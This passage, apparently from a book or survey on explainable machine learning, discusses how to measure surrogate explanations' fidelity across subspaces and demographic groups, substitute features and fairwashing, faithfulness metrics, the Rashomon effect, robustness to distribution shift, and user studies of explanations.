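The gap of 7 points is about 1.6 standard errors, short of the usual threshold of about 2. The data are compatible with a true gap anywhere from −2 to 16 points. A researcher would need about 320 cases in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true gap of 7 points at these levels.

Even a perfect score is uncertain when a subspace has few cases. If an explanation agrees with the black box on all 20 cases, its true fidelity there could be as low as 86 per cent, because an explanation with that fidelity would still match all 20 about 5 per cent of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05). More cases are often easy to get, because measuring fidelity doesn't require knowing the right answers. A hospital can use records of patients whose true diagnosis is unknown, as long as they resemble the patients it wants to study.

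### Subspaces found by search

These calculations assume that someone chose the subspace before looking at the results, but a search tries many conditions and keeps those with the most striking scores.

Suppose an explanation has a true fidelity of 90 per cent everywhere, and an algorithm tests 1,000 conditions that each pick out 100 cases. If the groups hardly overlap, the best will typically score about 98 per cent and the worst about 80. The algorithm could then report that the explanation is excellent in one region and poor in another, although its true fidelity is the same in both. On new cases from those regions, both scores would be about 90 per cent.

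The final figures therefore have to come from data that was not used in the search, as they did when Herbinger and colleagues tested GRANITE's regions. Choosing the depth of a tree or the number of regions is part of the search too. Balagopalan and colleagues used 50 per cent of each dataset to train the black box, 30 per cent to train the explanation, 10 per cent to choose the explanation's settings and 10 per cent for the final test.

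### Fidelity gaps between demographic groups

With this division, Balagopalan and colleagues compared fidelity across groups in four datasets:

- income above $50,000, for 48,842 people, by sex
- passing the bar exam, for 20,427 law students, by race (five groups)
- death in intensive care, for 21,139 patients, by sex
- reoffending, for 6,150 defendants, by race (two groups).

The table shows results for neural networks, using the agreement rate. The first number in each cell is how far the worst group falls below the overall average, and the second is the average gap between two groups, both in percentage points.

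| Data | LIME | Additive surrogate | Tree surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 6.9 / 20.6 | 0.8 / 2.4 | 1.1 / 3.4 |
| Bar exam | 21.4 / 12.2 | 13.5 / 7.3 | 11.5 / 7.4 |
| Intensive care | 0.8 / 1.4 | 1.2 / 2.2 | 1.1 / 2.0 |
| Reoffending | 0.9 / 2.4 | 0.2 / 0.6 | 0.9 / 2.3 |

The fidelity gaps are large for the bar exam data and small for the intensive-care and reoffending data. When the black box was a logistic regression, no group's fidelity was more than 3.7 points below the average.

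The group with the worst explanations need not be a minority. When there are two groups, the worse one's distance from the average equals the gap between the groups multiplied by the better group's share of the cases. For LIME on the income data, that distance was 6.9, a third of the 20.6 gap, so the group with the worse explanations made up about two-thirds of the people.

Balagopalan and colleagues call many of the gaps statistically significant because they tested above zero over five runs. But neither measure can be negative, so chance differences could pass this test. Five positive values are enough for p = 1/32, or about 0.03. The variation between runs is more informative. LIME's shortfall of 21.4 points on the bar exam had a standard deviation of 4.4, so it is unlikely to be pure noise. Part of it may still be noise, because the measure picks the worst of five groups from only about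 2,000 test students.

Giving more weight to the cases LIME got wrong reduced its gaps on three of the four datasets. Training the tree on equal numbers from each group mostly did not help. Explanations that used fewer features often had larger gaps, which is a problem because people prefer short explanations.

A surrogate can also misstate the gap between groups when it agrees with the model equally often in each. Suppose a bank's model approves 40 per cent of men and 30 per cent of women, and a surrogate agrees with it on 95 per cent of each group. If the surrogate's errors are all rejections for men and all approvals for women, it approves 35 per cent of both groups and the gap disappears. Balagopalan and colleagues prove that a surrogate changes the gap in approval rates by exactly the difference between the groups' average signed errors. An auditor should therefore check the direction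 of the errors as well as their number.

SHAP, the standard software for Shapley values, showed no gaps when it used all the features, because Shapley values add up to the black box's output. The agreement rate is therefore perfect by construction and doesn't measure whether the features have the right scores.

Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022), in *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, used measures that do test the scores. For one measure, they kept an explanation's five most important features fixed, added a little random noise to the rest, and recorded how much the predicted probability changed. A large change means the explanation missed something important. They applied six local methods to models of credit risk, student performance and reoffending, and compared groups by sex or race. The change in probability differed significantly between groups in 11 of 36 combinations of data, model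 and method. Another measure, how well the top features matched the largest weights of a logistic regression, differed significantly in 2 of 18 combinations.

Across all their measures, which also included stability and length, 30 of 162 comparisons were significant. At the 5 per cent level, chance alone would produce about eight at most, so some of the differences are probably real. But each test compared only five runs per group, so no single result is strong evidence. Dai and colleagues point out that a longer explanation for one group may be accurate, because the model may use more features for that group. Differential explanations are meant to show such differences.

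### Later studies of group gaps

*Gender Bias in Explainability* (Dhaini, Erdogan and colleagues, 2025) reports much higher rates. It compared explanations of five language models for texts about men and women, using six methods and seven measures, and found a significant difference in 72.4 per cent of 5,040 combinations. In 54.8 per cent, the difference was also large enough to matter by the paper's standard. More than 80 per cent of runs still showed a difference with models trained from scratch on perfectly balanced pairs of sentences, so biased training data cannot be the only cause.

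In those sentence pairs, however, the model's task was to recognise the gender, so the two groups were also the two labels, and a classifier may well need different evidence for each label. Differences were less common in data on reoffending, where sex was only one of several features. Standard tests that delete words gave a significant difference in 63 per cent of runs on that data, and tests that only partly mask words did so in fewer than 40 per cent.

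In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) traced the gaps to particular feature values. They had five language models turn Shapley values into written explanations for people who had received an unfavourable decision. After correcting for the number of tests, they found 19 differences in accuracy between groups, all in the three less accurate models. In data on Saudi employees, GPT-4o-mini gave the correct direction for the most important feature for 70 per cent of men and 37 per cent of women.

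The gap between women and men was a side effect of differences in work experience. Having one to five years of experience counted in an employee's favour, but GPT-4o-mini wrote the opposite in 37 of 39 cases, and 53 per cent of the women had that much experience, compared with 26 per cent of the men. An analyst who compares only demographic groups could miss a subspace defined by experience. One way to find it is to label each case by whether the explanation agrees with the black box and train a small tree on those labels, as Rida and colleagues do for two versions of a model. As with any search, the analyst then needs to check the result on new data.

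### Inputs unlike the training data

An explanation can also lose fidelity when the population changes. Suppose a network labels patients depressed if they have insomnia, while its surrogate labels them depressed if they take sleeping pills. In a hospital where everyone with insomnia takes pills and nobody else does, the two always agree. In another hospital, 40 per cent of patients have insomnia but only half of those, and nobody else, take pills, so agreement falls to 80 per cent. A test on held-out patients from the first hospital would not reveal the problem, so anyone who plans to use an explanation elsewhere should measure its fidelity on cases from there.

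Such changes can affect one group more than another. In simulations for *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024), Mhasawade, Rahman and colleagues removed part of one feature's range from a disadvantaged group's training data but kept the full range in the test data. The less the two ranges overlapped, the more the quality of LIME's explanations differed between groups. The differences also grew when the outcome depended on the features differently in the two groups, and when the model lacked a feature that affected the outcome. These effects were stronger for neural networks than for linear models.

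### When faithfulness metrics contradict one another

For feature scores, researchers often use "faithfulness" to describe tests that remove or add features and observe the model's output. They hoped these tests would settle disagreements between explanation methods. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 84 per cent of the practitioners interviewed said they encountered such disagreements in their daily work, and the paper suggests developing better metrics to identify the reliable explanation. But the metrics also give conflicting results. In their ICLR paper *Tackling the XAI Disagreement Problem with Adaptive Feature Grouping*, Laberge and Ahmad (2026) prove that the cause is interactions between the groups of features that an explanation scores. A group can be a single feature or, in an image, a patch of pixels.

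The function f = 3X₁X₂ + X₃ + 2X₄ shows how this happens in a case where X₁ = 2 and the other features equal 1, with the features again assumed to be independent. A deletion test measures a feature's full effect by removing it from the complete case, while an insertion test measures its pure effect by adding it when no other features are present.

| Scored feature or group | Change when removed | Change when added |
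|---|---|---|
| X₁ | 6 | 0 |
| X₂ | 6 | 0 |
| X₃ | 1 | 1 |
| X₄ | 2 | 2 |
| X₁ and X₂ together | 6 | 6 |

An explanation that ranks X₁ first does well on the deletion test and badly on the insertion test. If the explanation treats X₁ and X₂ as one group, the scores are 6, 1 and 2 on both tests. Laberge and Ahmad prove that when groups don't interact, one explanation is best on every faithfulness metric. They also show how to choose groups to reduce the disagreement.

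Grouping features makes the explanation harder to interpret than splitting the data on X₂, because the joint score of 6 does not show that the effect of X₁ reverses with X₂. A group of many features would be even harder to interpret, and putting all the features into one group would remove the disagreement but explain nothing.

### Checking an explanation part by part

A single fidelity figure does not show which statements in an explanation are wrong. *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) proposes checking each statement separately. It represents the model as a network of calculations and divides the network into parts. Each part needs a claim about what it does and evidence for that claim, such as a mathematical derivation or an experiment that removes the part. Every combination of parts also needs a claim and evidence, because knowing the effects of age and blood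 pressure, for example, does not show whether the model adds or multiplies them. The explanation is complete when the claims cover every part and every combination.

Their example is PREDICT, a model of heart-disease risk used in about a third of New Zealand's primary care practices. Its explanation has 12 claims about individual predictors, 4 about groups of predictors and 1 about the whole model. One claim is that each additional year of age raises the risk by about 7 to 8 per cent. But the effect of age in the model also depends on diabetes and blood pressure, so this figure cannot hold for every patient. Checking combinations of parts as well as individual parts should catch such exceptions.

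A dense neural network is much harder to divide than PREDICT, a statistical model with a published formula, because every unit in one layer connects to every unit in the next. Merry and colleagues calculate that even a network with 37 units and 336 connections has about 10¹⁰¹ possible parts, with nothing in its structure to suggest which are meaningful. They also say that collecting the evidence takes a lot of time, and that a model failing their test may still be explainable in some other way.

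An analyst can't inspect the parts of a true black box, but can still check a surrogate one rule at a time. For the two-level rules about depression, the analyst would test each of the four rules on new patients who meet its conditions, the tie-breaker on patients to whom two rules apply, and the default label on patients whom no rule covers. A doctor interested only in patients who exercise would need the results for r₃ and r₄, and for the tie-breaker and the default within that group.

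## Explanations that match the model's outputs but misstate its reasons

A rule can agree with a model on every new case and still name a feature that the model does not use. *Information-theoretic Evolution of Model Agnostic Global Explanations* (Verma, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with four loan applicants. The model predicts that two applicants from California, aged 27 and 31, will repay, and that two from Texas, aged 21 and 22, will default. The rules "over 25, will repay" and "from California, will repay" both match all four predictions, so the predictions don't reveal whether the model uses age or state.

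### When a substitute feature fits perfectly

Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, prove that an explanation can misstate a model's reasons even at a fidelity of 100 per cent. In their example, x₁ follows a standard normal distribution and x₂ always equals x₁. The black box outputs 1 when x₂ ≥ 0, and the explanation outputs 1 when x₁ ≥ 0. The two always agree, although they have no feature in common. People who would object to a model that uses x₂ could not tell from the explanation that this one does.

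Real features are seldom exact copies, so a second theorem covers approximate substitutes. Let L(T, B) be the share of cases on which T disagrees with the black box B. Call a model acceptable if it leaves out the features that users object to and includes those they expect. Then there is an acceptable explanation E₊ with

L(E₊, B) ≤ L(E, B) + 2ε_R + ε_A,

where E is the best readable explanation without this restriction. ε_R is the disagreement between B and the best acceptable model of any kind. ε_A is the fidelity lost when a readable explanation of that acceptable model has to be acceptable too. If L(E, B) is 3 per cent, ε_R is 2 per cent and ε_A is 1 per cent, then E₊ disagrees with the black box on at most 3 + 4 + 1 = 8 per cent of cases.

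Lakkaraju and Bastani expect ε_A to be small, because the acceptable model does not use the objectionable features. The bound then depends mainly on ε_R, which is low when other features can stand in for the missing ones, as a postcode can for race.

### Law students and a bail model

Lakkaraju and Bastani then tested whether such explanations affect trust. They recruited 47 law students, of whom 16 reported in-depth knowledge of bail decisions and 31 reported some familiarity. The students first marked which of the 37 features in a bail dataset a model should or should not use. They considered race and gender the most objectionable, and earlier jail terms and earlier failures to appear in court the most relevant.

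The model in the study used race and gender but neither of the two relevant features. It was a readable rule set, so the researchers could show it directly to some students. Each of 41 students saw either the model or one of three explanations of it, and said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

| What the student saw | Race and gender | Jail terms and missed court dates | Fidelity | Would deploy the model |
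|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | yes | no | 100% | 9.1% |
| Explanation | yes | yes | 98.9% | 10% |
| Explanation | no | no | 97.3% | 70% |
| Explanation | no | yes | 98.2% | 88% |

With about ten students per row, the difference between 70 and 88 per cent could be due to chance, but the gap between these two figures and the other two is too large to be. Fidelity cannot explain that gap, since the explanation with the lowest fidelity still persuaded 70 per cent of students. The researchers had also told the students that the explanations showed correlations, not causes.

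The remaining six students could use MUSE to examine the model, for example by asking for an explanation with race and gender in the outer conditions. Only one of them trusted the model. Six people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the result suggests that letting users choose the features gives some protection against misleading explanations.

Fairwashing is the deliberate use of a misleading explanation to make an unfair model look fair. Explanations can also mislead by accident, because explanation methods usually optimise fidelity and brevity, and an explanation that cites a substitute feature can score as well on both as one that cites the feature the model uses.

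### One model, two reported logics

Differential explanations are especially prone to this problem because features can be correlated in one subspace and independent in another. Suppose x₁ measures how much worse than average a patient sleeps, x₂ measures how many more sleeping pills than average the patient takes, and a network labels the patient depressed exactly when x₁ is positive. In clinic A, doctors prescribe pills according to need, so x₂ always has the same sign as x₁. In clinic B, the two features are independent, and each is positive for half of the patients.

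| Rule for the label "depressed" | Fidelity in A | Fidelity in B |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ is positive | 100% | 100% |
| x₂ is positive | 100% | 50% |

An explanation method could therefore report that the network relies on pills in clinic A and on sleep in clinic B, even though the network uses the same logic in both clinics and ignores pills. Because this explanation has a fidelity of 100 per cent in both clinics, measuring fidelity separately in each subspace would not reveal the error.

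MUSE can make this mistake because it gives the two rules the same score in clinic A, where they have the same length, cover the same patients and make no errors. It can even score the wrong rule higher, because it chooses from a fixed list of conditions, which might contain "x₁ above 0.2" but not "x₁ above 0". If x₁ follows a standard normal distribution, "x₁ above 0.2" matches the network on only 92 per cent of patients. The rule about pills then scores higher than the x₁ rule in clinic A, but lower in clinic B.

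R-LOCO is misleading in a different way. If it trains a model without x₁ to predict the network's labels, that model can still use pills to label every patient in clinic A correctly, but can do no better than guessing in clinic B. The importance of x₁ is therefore 0 in A and 1 in B, while the importance of x₂ is 0 in both. Clustering by these scores would separate the clinics and suggest that no feature matters in A. GADGET's PDP version would not split the data, because changing x₁ alone has the same effect on the network's output in both clinics.

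### Did the logic change, or only the data?

Two subspace explanations can differ because the model's logic differs between the subspaces, which is what the doctor wants to know about. They can also differ because of the distribution of the data in each subspace, the sample used for fitting, or an arbitrary choice among explanations that fit equally well.

A simple first check is to test the rules from both subspaces on the same patients. "x₁ is positive" works in both clinics, so the labels give no reason to believe that the network uses two logics, but they do not prove that it uses only one. A network that used pills in clinic A and sleep in clinic B would produce the same fidelity table, and no test on the recorded patients could distinguish it from a network that used the same logic in both clinics.

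To distinguish them, an analyst has to query the black box on a common set of inputs. One way is to take the patients of clinic B, change only the recorded clinic to A, and run the network again. If the network uses the same logic in both clinics, no label changes. If it uses pills in clinic A, half of the labels change, because half of these patients have x₁ and x₂ with opposite signs.

Changing features independently also works. If the analyst reverses the sign of x₁ and keeps x₂ fixed, the label flips for every patient in both clinics. Reversing only x₂ changes no labels.

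Both checks create patients who do not exist in clinic A, such as bad sleepers without pills. An apparent difference in logic may therefore come from extrapolation, a problem that also affects the PDP version of Herbinger and colleagues' GADGET. Small changes near where the label flips reduce this risk, but they are impossible for yes-or-no features.

Whether those unreal patients matter depends on the question. A doctor who only wants to predict the network's labels for clinic A's current patients can use either rule. But if the clinic stops prescribing pills, the doctor needs to know the network's output for bad sleepers without pills.

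Comparing marginal with conditional masking can also reveal dependence between features. In clinic A, x₂ has no marginal effect but a strong conditional one, while in clinic B it has neither. A theorem in Herbinger and colleagues' *GRANITE* shows that a gap like the one in clinic A comes from dependence between the features.

Verma and colleagues tested whole rule sets by removing the correlations between features. Their own method, MAGIX, takes conditions from LIME explanations and combines them into rules with a genetic algorithm, a search that repeatedly recombines and alters the best candidates. They measured fidelity on held-out cases, then on artificial cases where they drew each feature's value separately, at its usual frequencies. The table shows some of the results for sets of 20 rules.

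| Data | MAGIX, real cases | MAGIX, features drawn separately | MUSE, real cases | MUSE, features drawn separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car ratings | 94% | 93% | 87% | 88% |
| Tic-tac-toe positions | 96% | 91% | 89% | 89% |
| Wi-Fi signals | 95% | 64% | 64% | 39% |
| Mushrooms | 97% | 72% | 78% | 50% |

The car data contain every combination of six features once, so the features are independent and drawing them separately changes almost nothing. The Wi-Fi features are the strengths of seven signals that a phone receives in a room, and these depend on one another. Verma and colleagues take the drop in fidelity as a sign that the rules describe patterns in the data that the model does not use. But their score also counts every case that no rule covers as an error, and the model may behave erratically on combinations of signal strengths that do not occur in any room. The drop shows that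 the rules depend on the original distribution, but not how much of the drop comes from wrong features.

A difference in fidelity between subspaces can be just as hard to interpret. Eshbaugh trained a network to predict Californian house prices, using only the middle 80 per cent of the data by income, and fitted a linear surrogate to the network. The surrogate explained about 65 per cent of the variance in the network's predictions in both that middle group and the richest tenth, but only 29 per cent in the poorest tenth. Eshbaugh concludes that the network is highly non-linear at low incomes. However, explained variance also falls if the predictions vary less within a group. Reporting each group's typical gap, in dollars, between the surrogate's and the network's predictions would help separate the two possibilities.

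### Would the same difference appear again?

Explanations of two subspaces can differ even if the model's logic and the data distribution are the same in both, because each explanation is fitted to a finite sample. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) developed a test for this kind of noise in surrogate trees. At each node, the test estimates the probability that a fresh set of artificial cases would lead to a different split.

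Suppose the best split beats the runner-up by d on the Gini index, measured on n cases. On a fresh set of n cases, the difference varies around d with a standard deviation of about s√(2/n), where s measures how much individual cases vary. The estimated probability that the runner-up wins next time is therefore

Φ(−d√n / (s√2)),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If this is 20 per cent with 1,000 cases, lowering it to 5 per cent takes about 1,000 × (1.645/0.842)² ≈ 3,800 cases. When there are several rival splits, the method adds up their probabilities and generates more cases until the total is low enough or it reaches a limit.

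Zhou and colleagues found that this can take very large samples when rival splits are almost equally good. They warn that many surrogate trees may depend more on the cases used to build them than on the structure of the model. In clinic A, splits on x₁ and x₂ are exactly equally good, so even a very large sample would not show that one is better.

An analyst can refit a differential explanation many times on resampled data from each subspace and count how often the reported difference reappears. To estimate how much difference to expect from noise alone, the analyst can split clinic A's patients into two random halves and explain each half separately. If the method breaks ties at random, the two explanations will use different features half of the time.

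*φ-Table* (2025) reports both a surrogate's fidelity and this kind of stability. It shows how stable the surrogate's coefficients are under the bootstrap, which refits the surrogate on random samples drawn from the data with replacement. Herbinger and colleagues leave the uncertainty of GRANITE's regional explanations to future work.

An explanation can be stable across resamples and still be wrong. If MUSE's list contains only the poor cut-off for x₁, MUSE chooses the rule about pills for clinic A on nearly every sample. Resampling then makes the false difference look more certain.

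### Equally good surrogates and models

The two rules for clinic A are an instance of the Rashomon effect, which the statistician Leo Breiman named in 2001 after a film whose characters give conflicting accounts of the same crime. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) quotes his description of it as "a multitude of different descriptions" with about the same minimum error rate. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the ε-Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a relative tolerance ε of the best loss observed:

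L(f) ≤ (1 + ε) · L_best.

If the best model is wrong on 10 per cent of cases and ε is 0.05, the set contains every model that is wrong on at most 10.5 per cent.

For surrogates, the loss is the disagreement with the black box. An analyst can collect all the surrogates that are nearly as good as the best one and compare the features they use. This is becoming practical for simple models, because researchers can now list or represent whole Rashomon sets for decision trees and generalised linear models. The rule about sleep is in the sets for both clinics, and the rule about pills is only in the set for clinic A. The analyst should therefore not report, on this evidence, that the model uses different logic in the two clinics.

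More generally, the labels are evidence of two logics only if no single readable rule matches them about as well in both subspaces as separate rules do. The result depends on how much worse than the best surrogate a rule is allowed to be. If the analyst allows one percentage point, a single rule can pass even though the model treats 1 per cent of patients differently.

The Rashomon effect also applies to the black boxes themselves. According to *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), retraining a network with different starting values or a different data order typically gives a distinct network with nearly identical performance. One measure of how much such networks differ is ambiguity, the share of cases on which at least two of them disagree. But ambiguity can be zero even when the networks reach their outputs for different reasons. For example,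 a network that uses sleep everywhere and one that uses pills in clinic A would agree on every current patient.

If the hospital retrains its network, an explanation of the old one may therefore be wrong about the new one, even if the predictions stay the same. The explanation can still be right about the old network. The problem matters more to someone who wants to learn about depression from the explanation, because an equally accurate network might have led to a different conclusion. Breiman similarly worried about two statisticians fitting different models to the same data and drawing different conclusions about nature.

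*Evaluating the Ability of Explanations to Disambiguate Models in a Rashomon Set* (2026) proposes that explanations should differ if models make similar predictions through different mechanisms. If models share a mechanism and differ only on inputs unlike the data, their explanations for realistic inputs should be the same. These requirements are reasonable, but hard to meet for a true black box. In clinic A, for example, a model that uses sleep and one that uses pills make different predictions only for patients unlike those in the data.

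### Explanations that have to survive a shift

If a substitute feature works only under the original distribution, one remedy is to require the explanation to work under other distributions too. *Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* introduced a method called ROPE for this purpose. It looks for the explanation T that minimises

E[ max ℓ(T(x + δ), f(x + δ)) ], with the maximum over all permitted shifts δ.

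For each case, the method considers the shift that makes the mismatch ℓ between T and the black box f largest. No feature may move by more than δ_max, and their total movement may not exceed a second limit.

When the output is a number and ℓ is the absolute difference, an average worst-case mismatch of at most ε guarantees that changing any one feature by a permitted amount changes T and f by amounts that differ by at most 2ε on average. Ordinary fidelity does not give this guarantee.

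Suppose δ_max is 0.5 and x₁ follows a standard normal distribution in clinic A. About 38 per cent of patients have an x₁ within 0.5 of zero. For each of them, a permitted change in x₁ alone flips the network's label but not the prediction of the rule about pills. That rule therefore has a worst-case error of at least 38 per cent, while the rule "x₁ is positive" has none. But if no patient were that close to zero, permitted changes would never alter the sign of x₁, and some surrogates that rely on pills could still match the correct rule's worst-case error.

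The version of ROPE for rule sets does not fully implement this idea. It tries a sample of shifts and, to keep the objective submodular, checks only whether a rule applies to the original case. For example, if a patient in clinic A has x₁ = 0.3 and x₂ = 0.3, lowering x₁ by 0.5 changes the network's label. The printed formula counts this as an error for both rules, although "x₁ is positive" no longer applies after the shift. Both rules therefore get the same score in clinic A, even though only one is correct.

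The experiments used data from two American states, two school districts and two Californian counties. The researchers fitted each explanation on data from one place in a pair and tested it on data from the other. The black box was a five-layer neural network. "ROPE, several sets" first clusters the data and then fits a separate rule set to each cluster. Each cell gives the fidelity in the original place and then in the new one.

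| Method | Bail | School | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 79% → 64% | 68% → 57% | 81% → 69% |
| SHAP | 76% → 66% | 67% → 59% | 83% → 68% |
| MUSE | 75% → 59% | 66% → 51% | 79% → 61% |
| ROPE, one set | 64% → 61% | 65% → 63% | 73% → 69% |
| ROPE, several sets | 82% → 77% | 73% → 71% | 84% → 78% |

A small drop in fidelity is not impressive by itself, because fidelity that starts low has less room to fall. With a single rule set, ROPE's fidelity was between 1 and 11 points lower than MUSE's on the original data, but higher in every new place. With several sets, ROPE had the highest fidelity both on the original data and in the new places. On artificial data, where the researchers changed the correlations between features directly, ROPE lost less than 10 per cent of its fidelity and MUSE lost the most.

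These results still concern outputs. To test reasons, the researchers used rule sets as the black boxes, so the correct rules were known, and fitted the explanations on data from the other place. On the bail data, MUSE recovered an average of 4.4 of the black box's rules, and ROPE recovered about 6.2, whether it used one set or several. The number of features shared with the black box rose from 11.8 with MUSE to about 16 with ROPE. Because these are counts rather than proportions, they show that ROPE improved on MUSE but not how much of the black box it recovered. They also suggest that the rule version helps in practice, even though its formula cannot separate the two rules in clinic A.

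Verma and colleagues tried the simpler remedy of adding artificial cases, labelled by the model, to the data used to fit the rules. The results were mixed. On cases whose features were drawn separately, MUSE's fidelity rose from 39 to 70 per cent for the Wi-Fi data, while MAGIX's rose six points for the basketball player data but fell from 58 to 36 per cent for the data on abalone, a shellfish. MAGIX's fidelity on real abalone cases also fell, from 90 to 79 per cent, perhaps because rules that must also describe the model on unrealistic cases have less room to describe it on real ones.

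*Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) trains robust surrogates for networks that classify graphs. It compares the predictions and gradient-based explanations of the surrogate and the original on the same graphs, and reports that they are consistent. Comparing these explanations checks the model's reasons more directly than comparing predictions alone, but it requires the original model's gradients, which a black box does not provide.

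*Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) studies explanations of the internal representations of two language models, GPT-2 Small and Pythia-1.4B. It proves an upper limit on how much faithfulness the explanations lose when the data shifts. The limit grows with the size of the shift, measured by the change in the representations' second moments (the averages of their products). In the experiments, text from a different period caused the smallest shift and the smallest loss, while text from another domain and adversarial text caused larger ones.

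## Testing explanations on people

An explanation can match the model closely and still be useless to a doctor who misreads it. Researchers test explanations on people in three main ways, which differ in what counts as a right answer. In a reading test, people answer questions about what the explanation implies, and researchers check the answers against the explanation. In a prediction test, people predict the model's output, and researchers check the predictions against what the model does. In a decision test, people do a real task, such as making a diagnosis, with the model's help, and researchers check the decisions against the true outcome.

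The same answer can be right in one test and wrong in another. In the invented two-level rules for the depression network, rule r₄ labels patients who exercise and have no insomnia as healthy, but the network labels one of them, patient 10, as depressed. If patient 10 is in fact healthy, a doctor who follows the rule and answers "healthy" is right in a reading test and a decision test but wrong in a prediction test.

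### Reading the rules: the MUSE studies

Lakkaraju and colleagues ran three small studies of MUSE, using explanations of their five-layer depression network. In the main study, each of 33 participants saw an explanation from MUSE, IDS or BDL, assigned at random, and answered five questions about it. One question described a 65-year-old woman. Participants had to decide whether the explanation made it certain that she was healthy and, if not, which other conditions would have to hold.

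In another study, the researchers recruited 11 people and asked them the same five questions, but matched the explanation to each question. If a question was about a patient who smokes and does not exercise, the explanation had smoking and exercise in its outer conditions.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time per question |
|---|---|---|
| MUSE, matched to the question | 98.3% | 78 seconds |
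| MUSE | 94.5% | 160 seconds |
| IDS | 89.2% | 231 seconds |
| BDL | 83.7% | 369 seconds |

The differences in accuracy are weak evidence because the groups were so small. The paper does not give their sizes, but if the 33 participants were divided equally, each group gave 55 answers, and the MUSE group got about three more right than the IDS group. That gap is about one standard error, and the gap between MUSE and BDL is just under two. These figures overstate the evidence because five answers from one person are not independent. The differences in time are more striking, and they fit the earlier point that a reader of a decision list has to keep track of all the rules above the one that applies. However, the paper does not report how much the times varied between people.

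Matching the explanation to the question halved the time, but the researchers had chosen the features. A doctor using MUSE would have to decide which features to ask for, and the 78 seconds don't include the time that would take. The 11 participants also joined separately rather than being randomly assigned, so they may have differed from the others.

The last study compared MUSE with LIME. The researchers had planned to ask the same kind of questions, but the first few people found them almost impossible to answer with LIME, which does not specify which cases each local model covers. The researchers instead showed 12 people both kinds of explanation and asked which they would rather use for such questions. All 12 chose MUSE. This supports giving subspaces explicit borders, but it shows only a preference, and only for questions that LIME was not designed to answer.

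All the accuracy figures come from reading tests. If a rule covers the 65-year-old woman and labels her healthy, "yes, certain" counts as correct, even if the network labels her depressed. The difference can be large. Suppose a reader applies an explanation correctly with probability a, the explanation has fidelity F, and the two kinds of error are independent. With two labels, the reader then predicts the model correctly with probability

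aF + (1 − a)(1 − F),

where the second term covers cases in which the two errors cancel out. For a = 94.5 per cent and F = 80 per cent, roughly what MUSE reached on this network, the result is about 77 per cent.

### Predicting the model

A model is simulatable if people can predict its outputs. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test this. In forward simulation, people see an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they see an input, its output and an explanation, then predict the output for a changed input.

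Such tests can easily give misleading results. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, were the first to combine four precautions:

- They tested people on different cases from the ones they explained. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so it gives away the answer for its own case.
- They measured how well people predicted the model after seeing the same examples without explanations.
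- They balanced cases the model got right with cases it got wrong, so that people could not succeed by guessing the true label.
- They required an answer for every case, so that a method could not gain from explanations that apply to only a few cases.

Researchers tested five explanation methods on 32 students, using one network that classified film reviews and another that predicted whether people earn over $50,000. The students studied 16 examples with the network's outputs and predicted its outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted again. On the income data, LIME raised accuracy by 11 percentage points, from an average of 71 per cent. In the counterfactual tests, a method that compares each case with a similar known one raised accuracy by 9.5 points, from an average of 63 per cent. These were the only significant results among the 20 comparisons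 in the main tables, where chance alone would produce about one. The students' ratings of the explanations did not predict how much the explanations helped in the counterfactual tests, which is a reason to be cautious about the 12 people's preference for MUSE over LIME.

Those explanations were local, but *Rules or Weights?* (Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim, 2026) tested global surrogates on 340 people. The black boxes were two small networks with six features each. One rated wines, and the other classified mushrooms as edible or poisonous. People saw a decision tree, the weights of a linear model, or a mixture of both. The researchers called the labels "Type 1" and "Type 2" so that knowing about wine or mushrooms would not help, and chose cases so that every explanation agreed with the network 90 per cent of the time. Each person made 40 predictions, some with the explanation visible and some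 from memory.

With the tree visible, people predicted the network's output correctly for 79 per cent of mushrooms and 75 per cent of wines. When they had to rely on memory, accuracy fell to 64 per cent on both datasets. Hiding the weights made no significant difference to accuracy. On the wine data, people who had learned the weights did better from memory than those who had learned the tree (72 against 64 per cent). On the mushroom data, where the relationships are less linear, people who could see the tree did better than those who could see the weights (79 against 66 per cent). The better format therefore depends on the model and on whether people have the explanation in front of them.

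Someone who followed the tree perfectly would have scored 90 per cent. According to the formula above, scores of 79 and 75 per cent mean that people followed it correctly in about 86 and 81 per cent of cases. Misreading the tree therefore lowered their scores slightly more than the tree's own errors did, and a more faithful tree would have removed less than half of their errors.

In a further 40 trials, people tried to reverse the network's output by changing one feature. On the wine data, they succeeded in 44 per cent of trials with weights and 27 per cent with the tree. Earlier interviews with 24 students suggest why. Students using a tree often moved the first or last feature on the path just past its threshold, or repeated a change they had made before. Moving a feature just past a threshold works only if the network's output changes at about the same value. When Bin Rawshan and colleagues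 simulated their participants with a cognitive model, larger changes succeeded more often, which suggests that the explanations' thresholds were in the wrong places. A surrogate that agrees with the network on 90 per cent of cases can still mislead a doctor who wants to know what would change a patient's label.

All participants in this experiment had seen an explanation and learned the network's actual output after each of the first 40 predictions. The results therefore compare trees with weights but do not show how much either helps beyond examples alone.

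Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied the quality of the explanation instead. They showed 200 people curves that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes according to whether one short section contained a peak or a dip. A heat map highlighted the section that supposedly determined the class. For some groups, they moved the highlighting so that it only partly overlapped with the section that actually did.

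| Overlap with the true section | Average accuracy in predicting the AI |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

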